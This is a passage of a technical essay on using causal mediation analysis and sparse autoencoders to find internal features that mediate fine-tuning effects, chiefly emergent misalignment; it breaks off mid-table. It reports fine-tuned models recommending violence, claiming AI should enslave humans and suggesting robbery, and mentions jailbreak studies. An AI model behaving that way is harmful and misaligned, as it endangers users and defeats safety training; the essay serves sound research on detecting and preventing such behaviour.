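# Identifying the internal features that mediate fine-tuning effects on language model behaviour

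## What it means for a feature to mediate a fine-tuning effect

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model, usually on a small dataset with a narrow purpose, such as medical dialogues or examples of refusing dangerous requests. The model before this training is the base model, even if it has already gone through chat and safety training, and the model after it is the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour, but it also changes thousands of quantities inside the model, many of which may have no bearing on the behaviour of interest. Mediation analysis, a branch of causal statistics, can be used to separate the changes that affect the behaviour from those that don't. An internal feature mediates a fine-tuning effect if fine-tuning changes the feature and that change in turn alters the behaviour.

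Emergent misalignment, a much-studied case, is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security vulnerability and did not mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to security, such as recommending violence or asserting that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it.

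Something inside the model connects training on vulnerable Python code to advice about hiring a hitman. Betley and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that a single internal feature drives many kinds of harmful behaviour, so strengthening it to produce one kind also produces the others. Testing this claim about mediation requires some account of what a feature is.

### From weights to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds one vector for each token, and the layer updates it by addition:

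$$h^{\ell}_t = h^{\ell-1}_t + \text{Attn}^{\ell}_t + \text{MLP}^{\ell}_t$$

The attention term brings in information from the current and earlier tokens. The MLP term transforms the token's own vector using a multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer. These vectors are called activations, and each has about four thousand entries in a mid-sized model. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token.

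Fine-tuning changes only the weights, which are the same for every prompt and determine what each layer computes. The model computes its activations from the weights and the prompt, so the base and fine-tuned models produce different activations on the same prompt. These lead to different output probabilities and perhaps a different answer.

The vector's individual entries, called neurons, are awkward units to compare. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the vector space, spread over many neurons. A feature, in this sense, is a direction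 in a model's activations that stands for some property of the text, such as sarcasm, or of the model's state.

Nobody has a list of a model's true features, and there are infinitely many directions to search. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a finite list of candidates. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few active parts out of a large stock. An encoder turns the activation into a list of numbers $z$, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat h$ of the activation:

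$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit $z_k$ is a latent, an estimate of one feature. Its decoder direction $d_k$, the $k$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction in activation space that the latent represents, so the second equation amounts to $h \approx b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_k z_k d_k$. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as a bank of unlabelled detectors and the decoder as the part that generates.

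Researchers train the autoencoder on a large sample of activations. One standard loss, which *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses with $\lambda = 0.001$, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the latents' activations, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The number of latents varies widely between autoencoders. That study used 256, while *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used 2.1 million.

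A sparse autoencoder learns latents that help reconstruct activations, and its training loss does not depend on what the model goes on to write. For this reason, Mueller and colleagues class sparse autoencoders as a correlational method. The reconstruction is also imperfect, and the latents may leave out features that matter. An autoencoder can therefore supply candidate mediators, but showing that any of them mediates the effect requires other evidence.

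### Treatment, mediator and outcome

A mediator is a variable that a treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. In the textbook example, a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin itself affects the disease. The drug is the treatment, the patient's health is the outcome, and aspirin is a mediator.

For fine-tuning, the treatment $T$ is 0 for the base model and 1 for the fine-tuned model. The mediator $M$ is the activation of a feature on a given prompt. The outcome $Y$ is a measure of behaviour, such as the probability that the answer to that prompt is misaligned. The causal graph has an indirect path from fine-tuning through the feature to the behaviour, and a direct path that bypasses the feature.

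This third arrow, the direct path, is direct only relative to the chosen feature. It covers every other route, including all the other features that fine-tuning changed and any change in how later layers use the chosen one. A direct path remains even when the mediator is an entire layer. When the treatment is a change of prompt, a whole layer is a bottleneck, as Mueller and colleagues point out: replacing all its activations with those from a different prompt produces that prompt's output. But fine-tuning also changes the weights of later layers, so a fine-tuned model given all of the base model's activations at layer 20 could still produce different text from the base model.

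Causal claims compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and potential outcomes make the comparison exact. A potential outcome is the value that the outcome would take under a specified treatment, whether or not anyone applies that treatment. Write $Y_1(u)$ for the behaviour of the fine-tuned model on prompt $u$ and $Y_0(u)$ for that of the base model, and likewise $M_1(u)$ and $M_0(u)$ for the feature. Write $Y_{t,m}(u)$ for the behaviour of model $t$ when an experimenter forces the feature to the value $m$. A feature is then a mediator on prompt $u$ if

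$$M_1(u) \neq M_0(u) \quad\text{and}\quad Y_{t,M_1(u)}(u) \neq Y_{t,M_0(u)}(u) \ \text{ for } t=0 \text{ or } t=1$$

A feature mediates a fine-tuning effect if fine-tuning changes the feature, and changing the feature alone by the same amount, in the base model, the fine-tuned model or both, changes the behaviour. Differences between potential outcomes give the indirect effect, which measures how much of the change in behaviour passes through the feature, and the direct effect, which measures how much does not.

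In a drug trial, each patient either takes the drug or does not, so researchers observe only one of the two potential outcomes. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that language models do not have this problem, because an experimenter can run the same input under any intervention. This makes them unusually well suited to mediation analysis, which was developed to study people. The psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny popularised the method in 1986 as a series of regressions. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland restated it in terms of potential outcomes in 1992, as did the computer scientist Judea Pearl in 2001.

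Vig and colleagues then applied mediation analysis to language models, with a prompt edit as the treatment. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" about 0.14 times the probability of "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13. They tested single neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) as mediators and found that relatively few of them mediated much of the effect. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) recounts that the procedure has since become a standard tool, often called activation patching. Mueller and colleagues recast all of mechanistic interpretability as a search for mediators. They sort the field by the kind of unit that researchers choose (layers, neurons, heads, directions), and they prefer units that explain the most behaviour with the fewest parts while staying faithful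 to the original model.

### Change and influence

The definition of a mediator has two conditions, and a feature can meet either without the other. That leaves four possibilities.

The "toxic persona" latent of Wang and colleagues is the best-known candidate for a feature that mediates emergent misalignment. Its activation rises after fine-tuning on bad advice. Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o, an intervention called steering, produces misaligned answers, and subtracting it from those of the fine-tuned models suppresses them. These results are good evidence that the latent influences misalignment, but they do not quite meet the definition of mediation, because the change in activation from steering need not match the one from fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues chose the steering strength to get the largest effect they could while keeping incoherent answers to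 10% or less.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) used an autoencoder trained on the base and fine-tuned models together. Steering with one latent strongly induced misalignment in the base model, while steering against it in the fine-tuned model suppressed misalignment to a lesser degree. One possible explanation is that part of the fine-tuning effect depends on other mechanisms, which removing a single feature does not block.

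Fine-tuning can also change a feature that does not affect the behaviour. Suppose that fine-tuning on bad medical advice makes a latent for the names of medicines more active. If raising the latent in the base model and lowering it in the fine-tuned model both leave the rate of harmful answers unchanged, the increase is a side effect of the training. A latent that responds to harmful text is easier to mistake for a mediator if only activations are compared. A misaligned model processes its own harmful text as it continues writing, so the latent will be more active in the fine-tuned model even if it has no part in starting the harmful answer.

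It is hard to say how common such features are, but there is evidence that the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. They measured how far attention patterns and activations shifted in each layer, and separately estimated how much each layer's components contributed to task performance. The two quantities correlated only weakly, and the layers that shifted most were often not those that contributed most. This is a reason for caution about features but not a direct measurement of them, because the study examined whole layers and estimated what drives the fine-tuned model's performance rather than what drives its difference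 from the original model.

Correlation fails because a latent's activation rises and falls with many others on ordinary prompts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the change in a model's output predicted by regressing that output on a latent's activation across ordinary prompts with the actual effect of editing the activation along the latent's direction. Because other latents vary with it, the regression estimate can include their influence, whereas the edit changes only that latent.

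Interventions also need a control, because almost any disturbance of a fine-tuned model might weaken what it has learned. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), replacing the contributions of five selected attention heads with those from the base model reduced misalignment more than matched random replacements did. Only the difference between the two effects supports a claim about those particular heads.

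A feature can influence a behaviour without mediating fine-tuning's effect on it, if fine-tuning leaves the feature nearly unchanged. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a direction in three open chat models that separates harmful from harmless requests. Steering a harmless request along this direction made the models treat it as harmful and could lead them to refuse. But when fine-tuning taught models to accept harmful requests, their internal representation of harmfulness hardly changed, so it cannot have mediated the shift from refusing to complying. The shift must come from another feature, or from a change in how later layers use the information that a request is harmful. Both belong to the direct path, the part of the effect that does not go through a change in the harmfulness feature.

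For any one behaviour, most latents in a large dictionary are probably neither changed nor influential. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes a latent that is active on every token that follows a punctuation mark. There is no obvious reason why fine-tuning on insecure code would alter this latent, or why the latent would affect whether a model praises violence. Which of the four cases a latent falls into depends on the behaviour being studied, since the same latent could have no effect on misalignment but determine the length of answers.

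A feature mediates a fine-tuning effect only if fine-tuning changes it and it influences the model's behaviour. Distinguishing mediators from other features is useful for, among other things, early warning. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was bad. Misalignment scores were still 0% at that share but rose at larger ones, so the latent could give warning before it mediated any measurable effect. A warning based on a feature that doesn't influence behaviour could be triggered by harmless fine-tuning and miss the harmful kind.

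Prevention depends on the distinction even more, because suppressing a feature that has no causal role achieves nothing. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) first listed the latents that had shifted most between a base model and a misaligned one, then kept only those that could both induce misalignment in the base model and repair it in the misaligned one. When they fine-tuned again with a penalty on moving those latents in the harmful direction, emergent misalignment fell by up to 95%, and the models still learned the narrow task. Misalignment returned with much longer training. The evidence is consistent with the effect moving to other features or layers, so the latents that carry an effect in one fine-tuned model may not carry it in the next.

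## Setting up the comparison: treatment, units and outcome

Before looking for mediators, a researcher has to decide what to compare the fine-tuned model with, whether the conclusion will be about one model or about a training recipe, and how to turn behaviour into a number. These choices define the effect, so two studies of the same fine-tuned model can find different mediators just because they chose differently.

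### Four possible treatments

Comparing the base model with the fine-tuned model is only one of the available designs.

| Treatment | $T=0$ | $T=1$ | What the effect includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Everything that training changed |
| Data | Model fine-tuned on good data | Model fine-tuned on matched bad data | What the bad content adds |
| Dose | Less bad data, or an earlier training step | More bad data, or a later step | What the extra dose adds |
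| Prompt | One prompt | Another prompt, same model | How that model tells the prompts apart |

Comparing weights on the same prompt suits someone who wants to know why a particular model changed. But some of the change may have little to do with what the training data taught. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and found that even training on secure code degraded alignment somewhat. They therefore define emergent misalignment as a difference between two fine-tuned models:

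$$Y_{\text{insecure}} - Y_{\text{secure}} = (Y_{\text{insecure}} - Y_{\text{base}}) - (Y_{\text{secure}} - Y_{\text{base}})$$

Subtracting one fine-tune's change from the other's cancels out the base model and any change that the two share. The same subtraction works on features. If a latent becomes equally active in both models because all the training data is Python, the subtraction removes it from the list of candidates.

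The more closely a control matches the treatment, the more unrelated effects of fine-tuning it removes. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama model on ordinary instruction data with no safety-related questions, and it became much more willing to fulfil unsafe requests. When they replaced the human-written answers with answers the model itself had generated, most of the increase disappeared. The increase therefore came mostly from the content or format of the human-written answers rather than from the process of fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing only the format of the training data can change how much misalignment results, so good medical advice in short paragraphs would be a poor control for bad advice in bulleted lists. The educational dataset of Betley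 and colleagues is a much closer match, because the insecure code stays the same and only the user's reason for wanting it differs.

The choice of control can determine whether there is an effect to explain. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the insecure and educational versions of the code and sampled 400 answers from each resulting model. The original model gave no misaligned answers, the insecure-code models gave 1.8% to 5.2%, and the educational-code models gave 4.5% to 8.0%. Insecure code therefore increased misalignment relative to the original model, but had no effect, or a slightly negative one, relative to the educational-code control.

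A control fine-tune can also move the behaviour in the other direction. In one of the experiments by Fraser and colleagues, training for a single pass on self-generated answers made the model safer than it was before training. Subtracting such a control would add its improvement to the apparent harm of the bad data. Including the base model as a third condition takes little extra work and shows which fine-tuned model's behaviour changed.

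Dose can mean the share of bad examples, which requires a separate training run for each level, or the training step, which requires only saved checkpoints from a single run. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment usually rises as training loss falls. The rise can come after the model has learned the task. In one run of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, Schreiber and Goldstein found that after 8 of 40 steps the model had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill but was not measurably more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. Its misalignment then rose sharply. Comparing step 8 with step 40 would therefore exclude most of the changes involved in learning to write insecure code and keep those that accompanied the rise in misalignment.

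Interpretability research more often varies the prompt. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" in one run and "The Colosseum is in" in another. The experimenter copies an activation from the first run into the second. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

Swapping activations between two prompts in one model can't show what fine-tuning did, because both runs use the same weights. Suppose a misaligned model answers "I need money, and quick" by suggesting a bank robbery. Swapping activations between this prompt and one about boredom might single out a latent that detects questions about money. That latent could be just as active in the base model, which answers the same prompt by suggesting freelance work, in which case it would not mediate the effect of fine-tuning.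 A cross-model design makes fine-tuning the treatment by holding the input fixed and moving activations from one model to the other. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this design from the standard one, which uses one model and two inputs.

### Prompts or training runs

Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, define sample size as the number of entities that independently receive a treatment, however many measurements each one supplies. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice might weigh one male and one female brain five times each. This produces ten numbers, but the sample still contains only one mouse of each sex. Counting repeated measurements as separate observations is an error they call pseudoreplication, and they found it in nearly half of 200 published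 animal studies.

One base model and one fine-tuned model are in the same position as the two mice. Ten thousand answers can establish precisely how these two models differ on prompts like the ones in the test. The prompts are the units for that comparison, since each prompt goes to both models. But the answers can't show what would happen if someone repeated the training with a different random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. Testing a claim about a procedure, such as "fine-tuning on bad medical advice activates this latent", requires several training runs, and the sample size is the number of runs.

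Repeated training runs can differ a good deal. Fraser and colleagues trained five models in each condition, and in the most extreme case the share of unsafe requests that the models fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open models with two seeds. Only two models were significantly more misaligned than their controls with both seeds, and three were with just one. A single run of Llama-3.1-70B, one of those three, would have shown a significant effect or none depending on the seed.

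*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) recommends a control condition that repeats the training recipe with only the seed changed. The spread of results is the noise that a real effect has to exceed. In that project, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the error bar usually quoted. Repeated training takes a lot of compute, and many studies do without it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and dataset with one run each, so its intervals describe only variation in the evaluation data.

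Several fine-tuning runs from one base model still sample only one base model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 small base models the same safety training under two seeds each, then tested all 150 resulting models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often jailbreaks succeeded, the particular base model for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, all with wide uncertainty intervals. Which jailbreaks succeeded hardly depended on the safety-training seed, since the success rates of individual prompts correlated at 0.984 between two models trained from the same base. The correlation was 0.811 between base models that differed only in their pretraining seed. Extra fine-tuning seeds are therefore most useful for estimating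 the size of an effect precisely, and a claim about other base models requires testing other base models.

### Why 440 answers are worth about 119

Even for a claim about only one pair of models, the number of answers overstates the evidence. Wang and colleagues evaluated misalignment on 44 prompts. Sampling 10 answers to each would give 440 answers, but answers to the same prompt partly repeat the same information, because some prompts tend to elicit misaligned answers and others almost never do.

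The intra-prompt correlation $\rho$ measures this. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they are identical. Education researchers face the same problem with pupils who share a class, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, called the design effect. With $m$ answers per prompt and $\rho = 0.3$,

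$$\text{DE} = 1 + \rho(m-1) = 1 + 0.3 \times 9 = 3.7, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{440}{3.7} \approx 119$$

If 20% of the answers are misaligned, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.7 percentage points, and the corrected formula gives plus or minus 7.2 points. Doubling the number of answers per prompt would raise the effective sample size only to 131, and adding even more answers per prompt could not raise it above $44/0.3 \approx 147$. Doubling the number of prompts would raise it to 238.

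A correlation of 0.3 is a little higher than some measured values. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, found 0.171, which reduced 8,830 responses to an effective sample size of 1,716. *Who Gets Named* (2026) found 0.258, which reduced 2,400 answers to an effective 407. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the answers to each prompt and treating those averages as the data, which gives a valid interval without an estimate of $\rho$.

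### Turning behaviour into a number

The judged rate of misaligned answers in free generation is the outcome closest to what people care about. The model writes an answer, and a second language model scores it from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score meets a threshold, which varies between papers. Nadaf sets the threshold at 50, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* sets it at 70.

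The choice of questions affects the measured rate even more. Betley and colleagues reported a 20% rate of misaligned answers for fine-tuned GPT-4o on eight questions they had selected, but the rate was 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Judges' scores are also coarse. Nadaf's judge used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so the rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score.

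Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of words less random. At temperature zero a model always picks the most likely token, so on a true-or-false question a 60% chance of answering "true" becomes a certainty. This removes the randomness within each prompt but increases the differences between prompts. In Miller's example, it triples the smallest variance that resampling could achieve.

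A log-probability margin avoids sampling altogether. The researcher fixes one misaligned answer $a^+$ and one aligned answer $a^-$ for each prompt $q$, and computes how much more probable model $t$ makes the misaligned one. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* divides by the answers' lengths in tokens:

$$S_t(q) = \frac{\log p_t(a^+\mid q)}{|a^+|} - \frac{\log p_t(a^-\mid q)}{|a^-|}$$

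The effect of fine-tuning on the prompt is $S_1(q) - S_0(q)$. This difference can reveal a shift too small to produce any misaligned answers in a few hundred samples, and recomputing it for thousands of candidate features is computationally feasible.

A margin is harder to interpret than a rate, though. In that study, the average margin on ten validation prompts rose by 0.29 or 0.30 in all three fine-tuned models, while their judged rates on a larger set of prompts ranged from 26.8% to 34.5%. One of the three models had written all the fixed answers, which may favour it. A margin can also rise because the aligned answer became less likely for reasons unrelated to misalignment, so it helps to report the likelihoods of the two answers separately. But Nadaf found that a margin-based measure distinguished insecure from educational code where judged rates did not.

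If a single token settles the behaviour, as in a multiple-choice question, the next-token logit difference is simpler still. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores to probabilities. The conversion divides every exponentiated score by the same total, which cancels:

$$\text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(b) = \log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}$$

This works well for "he" against "she" in Vig and colleagues' nurse example, but badly for emergent misalignment, because no pair of tokens separates good from bad answers to "hey I feel bored". For such behaviour, it makes sense to use the margin to search for features and then confirm the important results by judging freely generated answers.

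### Whose text the models read

A feature has a separate value at every token, so measuring it requires text. The base and fine-tuned models soon write different answers, and if each model is measured on its own answer, a latent that merely responds to harmful text can again be mistaken for a mediator.

Reading activations on the prompt alone removes this problem, since both models see the same tokens. Some evidence suggests that the prompt is a good place to look. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) replaced a base model's stored representations of earlier tokens, which attention uses when the model generates each new token, with those from a fine-tuned model. Replacing only the prompt's representations generally made the base model show behaviours such as always answering in German. Replacing the representations of the answer's tokens as well transferred much of the misalignment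 of a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The base model's misalignment rate rose from 0% to 4.8%, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tuned model. Learned skills such as extracting records into a structured format mostly did not transfer, so a search confined to the prompt could miss the features behind them.

Researchers can also compare the two models on text unrelated to the behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this with the first few tokens of random text, where the activation differences still indicate what the fine-tuning was about. This can reveal features that fine-tuning changed on text in general, but mediation depends on the values of those features on the prompts where the behaviour occurs.

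Teacher forcing extends the comparison to whole answers. The researcher feeds both models the same text and records activations and probabilities at each token, regardless of what either model would have written. Every log-probability margin over a multi-token answer involves teacher forcing, because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens:

$$\log p_t(a\mid q) = \sum_{j} \log p_t(a_j \mid q, a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})$$

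Each term conditions on the same earlier words for both models. This blocks one route by which fine-tuning acts, in which changes to the early words alter later activations and, through them, the later words.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the chance that an answer to "I need money, and quick" begins with "Rob" from 0.1% to 10%. After that word, the base model may be almost as likely as the fine-tuned one to continue with "a bank". Teacher forcing would then show a large change at the first word and very little afterwards. In free generation, up to a tenth of the fine-tuned model's answers would continue from that word into a full criminal plan.

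A latent that keeps the plan going twenty words later might therefore mediate the effect in free generation but not under teacher forcing. Both results would be valid, because the two setups measure different total effects. Teacher forcing isolates how fine-tuning changes the processing of a given text, which is often more useful for finding where the change originates. But the share of that effect a latent mediates can't be taken as its share of the effect on the judged rate.

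### Estimating the total effect

For one pair of models, let $d_i$ be the average outcome of the fine-tuned model on prompt $i$ minus that of the base model. Over $n$ prompts, the total effect and its standard error are

$$\widehat{TE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad SE = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The 95% interval is about $\widehat{TE} \pm 1.96\,SE$ when there are many independently chosen prompts. With few prompts, or a more complicated estimate, researchers often use a bootstrap. They draw $n$ prompts at random with replacement, keep all the answers to each one, recompute the effect, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

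Taking differences prompt by prompt removes variation that the two models share. Miller calculates that this cuts the variance by a third if the models' scores correlate at 0.5. It doesn't help if the base model scores zero on every prompt, as often happens with misalignment rates, but it can help considerably with margins.

For a claim about a training procedure, each run gives one estimate of the total effect, and the confidence interval has to be calculated from the spread between runs. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports three runs of one fine-tune, which raised a measure of stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. The mean increase is 0.82 points, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about −0.08 to 1.73. The interval includes zero, even though the measure rose in all three runs, because three runs give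 only a rough estimate of the variability. The paper reports the range of results instead of a confidence interval.

The total effect needs its own uncertainty interval because the proportion mediated is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. Suppose the indirect effect is 1 point and the total effect is estimated at 2 points, with an interval from −1 to 5. The estimated proportion is 50%, but it would be 200% if the true total effect were 0.5 points and −100% if it were −1 point. A proportion below 0% or above 100% can result from estimation error, but it can also be real, because a feature may increase the behaviour while the direct path decreases it. Two large effects can then cancel and leave a total effect near zero.

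*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* reports that the proportion mediated is unstable with fewer than 500 participants and can be large even when the underlying effects are too small to matter. *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models* found in simulations that it could be badly biased even with 500 or 1,000 observations if the direct effect was zero or small. These thresholds come from regressions on human data and are only a rough guide for language models, but an effective sample of 119 answers is well below them. Nadaf reports a ratio only when the interval for its denominator excludes zero. When the interval includes zero, a study can still report the indirect effect alone, in percentage points or units of the margin, with its own interval.

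## Choosing the quantity: natural direct and indirect effects

The "indirect effect" in the proportion mediated can mean the change in behaviour when the base model receives the feature's fine-tuned values. It can also mean how much of the change from fine-tuning disappears when the fine-tuned model receives the feature's base values. These two quantities can differ by a factor of three for the same feature, so a researcher has to decide which one to measure.

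### Four combinations of model and feature

Both definitions start from the potential outcome $Y_{t,m}(u)$, the behaviour of model $t$ on prompt $u$ with the feature forced to $m$. Now let $m$ be the value that the feature takes in model $t'$ on the same prompt. Averaging over $n$ prompts gives

$$Y(t,M(t')) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_{t,\,M_{t'}(u_i)}(u_i)$$

Here $t$ is the model that runs and $t'$ is the model that supplies the feature's values. If they are the same model, the intervention changes nothing, so $Y(1,M(1))$ is the behaviour of the intact fine-tuned model. If they differ, the result is a mixed state that neither model produces on its own.

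Suppose that the outcome is the rate of misaligned answers, and that the four combinations give these invented results:

| | Feature at base values, $M(0)$ | Feature at fine-tuned values, $M(1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, $t=0$ | 2% | 12% |
| Fine-tuned model, $t=1$ | 10% | 40% |

Each standard effect is the difference between two cells, except the controlled direct effect, which needs two more runs with the feature held at a fixed value.

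| Effect | Definition | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | $Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))$ | 40 − 2 = 38 |
| Natural direct effect | $Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))$ | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Pure indirect effect | $Y(0,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))$ | 12 − 2 = 10 |
| Total indirect effect | $Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0))$ | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Total direct effect | $Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(1))$ | 40 − 12 = 28 |
| Controlled direct effect at $m$ | $Y(1,m) - Y(0,m)$ | 5.5 at $m=0$ |

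Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, used the term "pure direct effect" for the effect of an exposure that remains when the intermediate variable (the mediator) stays at the value it would have for each person without the exposure. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) adopted the same definition but changed "pure" to "natural", to contrast it with the controlled direct effect, for which the experimenter sets the mediator to the same chosen value for everyone.

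In Pearl's version of the aspirin example, the indirect effect is the change in an untreated patient's condition if they are given as much aspirin as they would have taken if treated. Because the patient doesn't receive the drug, any change must come from the aspirin that the drug would have led them to take. In fine-tuning, this situation corresponds to the 12% cell, in which the base model's weights run with the feature's fine-tuned values.

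### Two ways to split 38 points

Adding and subtracting one of the mixed cells splits the total effect into a direct and an indirect part. Using the fine-tuned model with base values gives

$$\underbrace{Y(1,M(1))-Y(0,M(0))}_{38} = \underbrace{Y(1,M(1))-Y(1,M(0))}_{\text{total indirect, }30} + \underbrace{Y(1,M(0))-Y(0,M(0))}_{\text{natural direct, }8}$$

and using the base model with fine-tuned values gives

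$$\underbrace{Y(1,M(1))-Y(0,M(0))}_{38} = \underbrace{Y(1,M(1))-Y(0,M(1))}_{\text{total direct, }28} + \underbrace{Y(0,M(1))-Y(0,M(0))}_{\text{pure indirect, }10}$$

Both equations are exact. The proportion mediated is 79% (30/38) if the numerator is the total indirect effect and 26% (10/38) if it is the pure indirect effect. A paper could therefore report, from the same measurements, that the feature explains most of the misalignment or only about a quarter of it.

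The two splits correspond to changing the model in opposite orders. Going from base to fine-tuned, we can change the feature first (2% to 12%) and everything else second (12% to 40%), or everything else first (2% to 10%) and the feature second (10% to 40%). Pearl writes the total effect as the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse transition, from fine-tuned to base. Undoing the fine-tuning of the feature alone takes the fine-tuned model from 40% to 10%, a change of −30 points, so the total effect is 8 − (−30) = 38 points. In a linear system, the backward change is the forward change with its sign flipped, so both orders give the same indirect effect.

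Natural direct and pure indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, and both can be zero when the total is large. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the natural direct and pure indirect effects are both zero, even though the patient recovers. The proteins mediate 0% of the effect by the pure indirect definition and 100% by the total indirect one.

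### Mediated interaction

In the misalignment example, the natural direct effect of 8 and the pure indirect effect of 10 leave 20 of the 38 points unaccounted for. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, gave this remainder its own place. The usual indirect effect, he showed, is the sum of a pure indirect effect and a mediated interaction, which makes three parts in all:

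$$TE = NDE + PIE + INT_{med}, \qquad 38 = 8 + 10 + 20$$

$$INT_{med} = Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(1)) + Y(0,M(0)) = 40 - 10 - 12 + 2 = 20$$

The mediated interaction is the part of the effect that needs both the changed feature and the other fine-tuned changes. For example, fine-tuning might make a persona latent more active and also make later layers respond to it more strongly. None of the 20 points of interaction would appear if either change were missing. The total indirect effect and the total direct effect both include these 20 points, so adding the two effects counts the interaction twice and gives 30 + 28 = 58 points for an effect of 38.

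Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that mediated interaction can carry important clinical and biological information, although statistical analyses often treat it as a nuisance. In the fine-tuning example it is the largest of the three parts, and leaving it out would hide the main result, that most of the feature's effect occurs in combination with other changes.

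The interaction can also be negative. If misalignment were 2% with neither the feature's change nor the other changes, and 40% with either or both, the pure indirect effect would be 38 points, the total indirect effect zero and the mediated interaction −38 points. Features that serve as backups for each other can produce this pattern.

Whether there is an interaction at all may depend on the scale. Pearl notes that a ratio or some other comparison could replace the difference in the definitions. On the log-odds scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the results of the example look quite different:

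| | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
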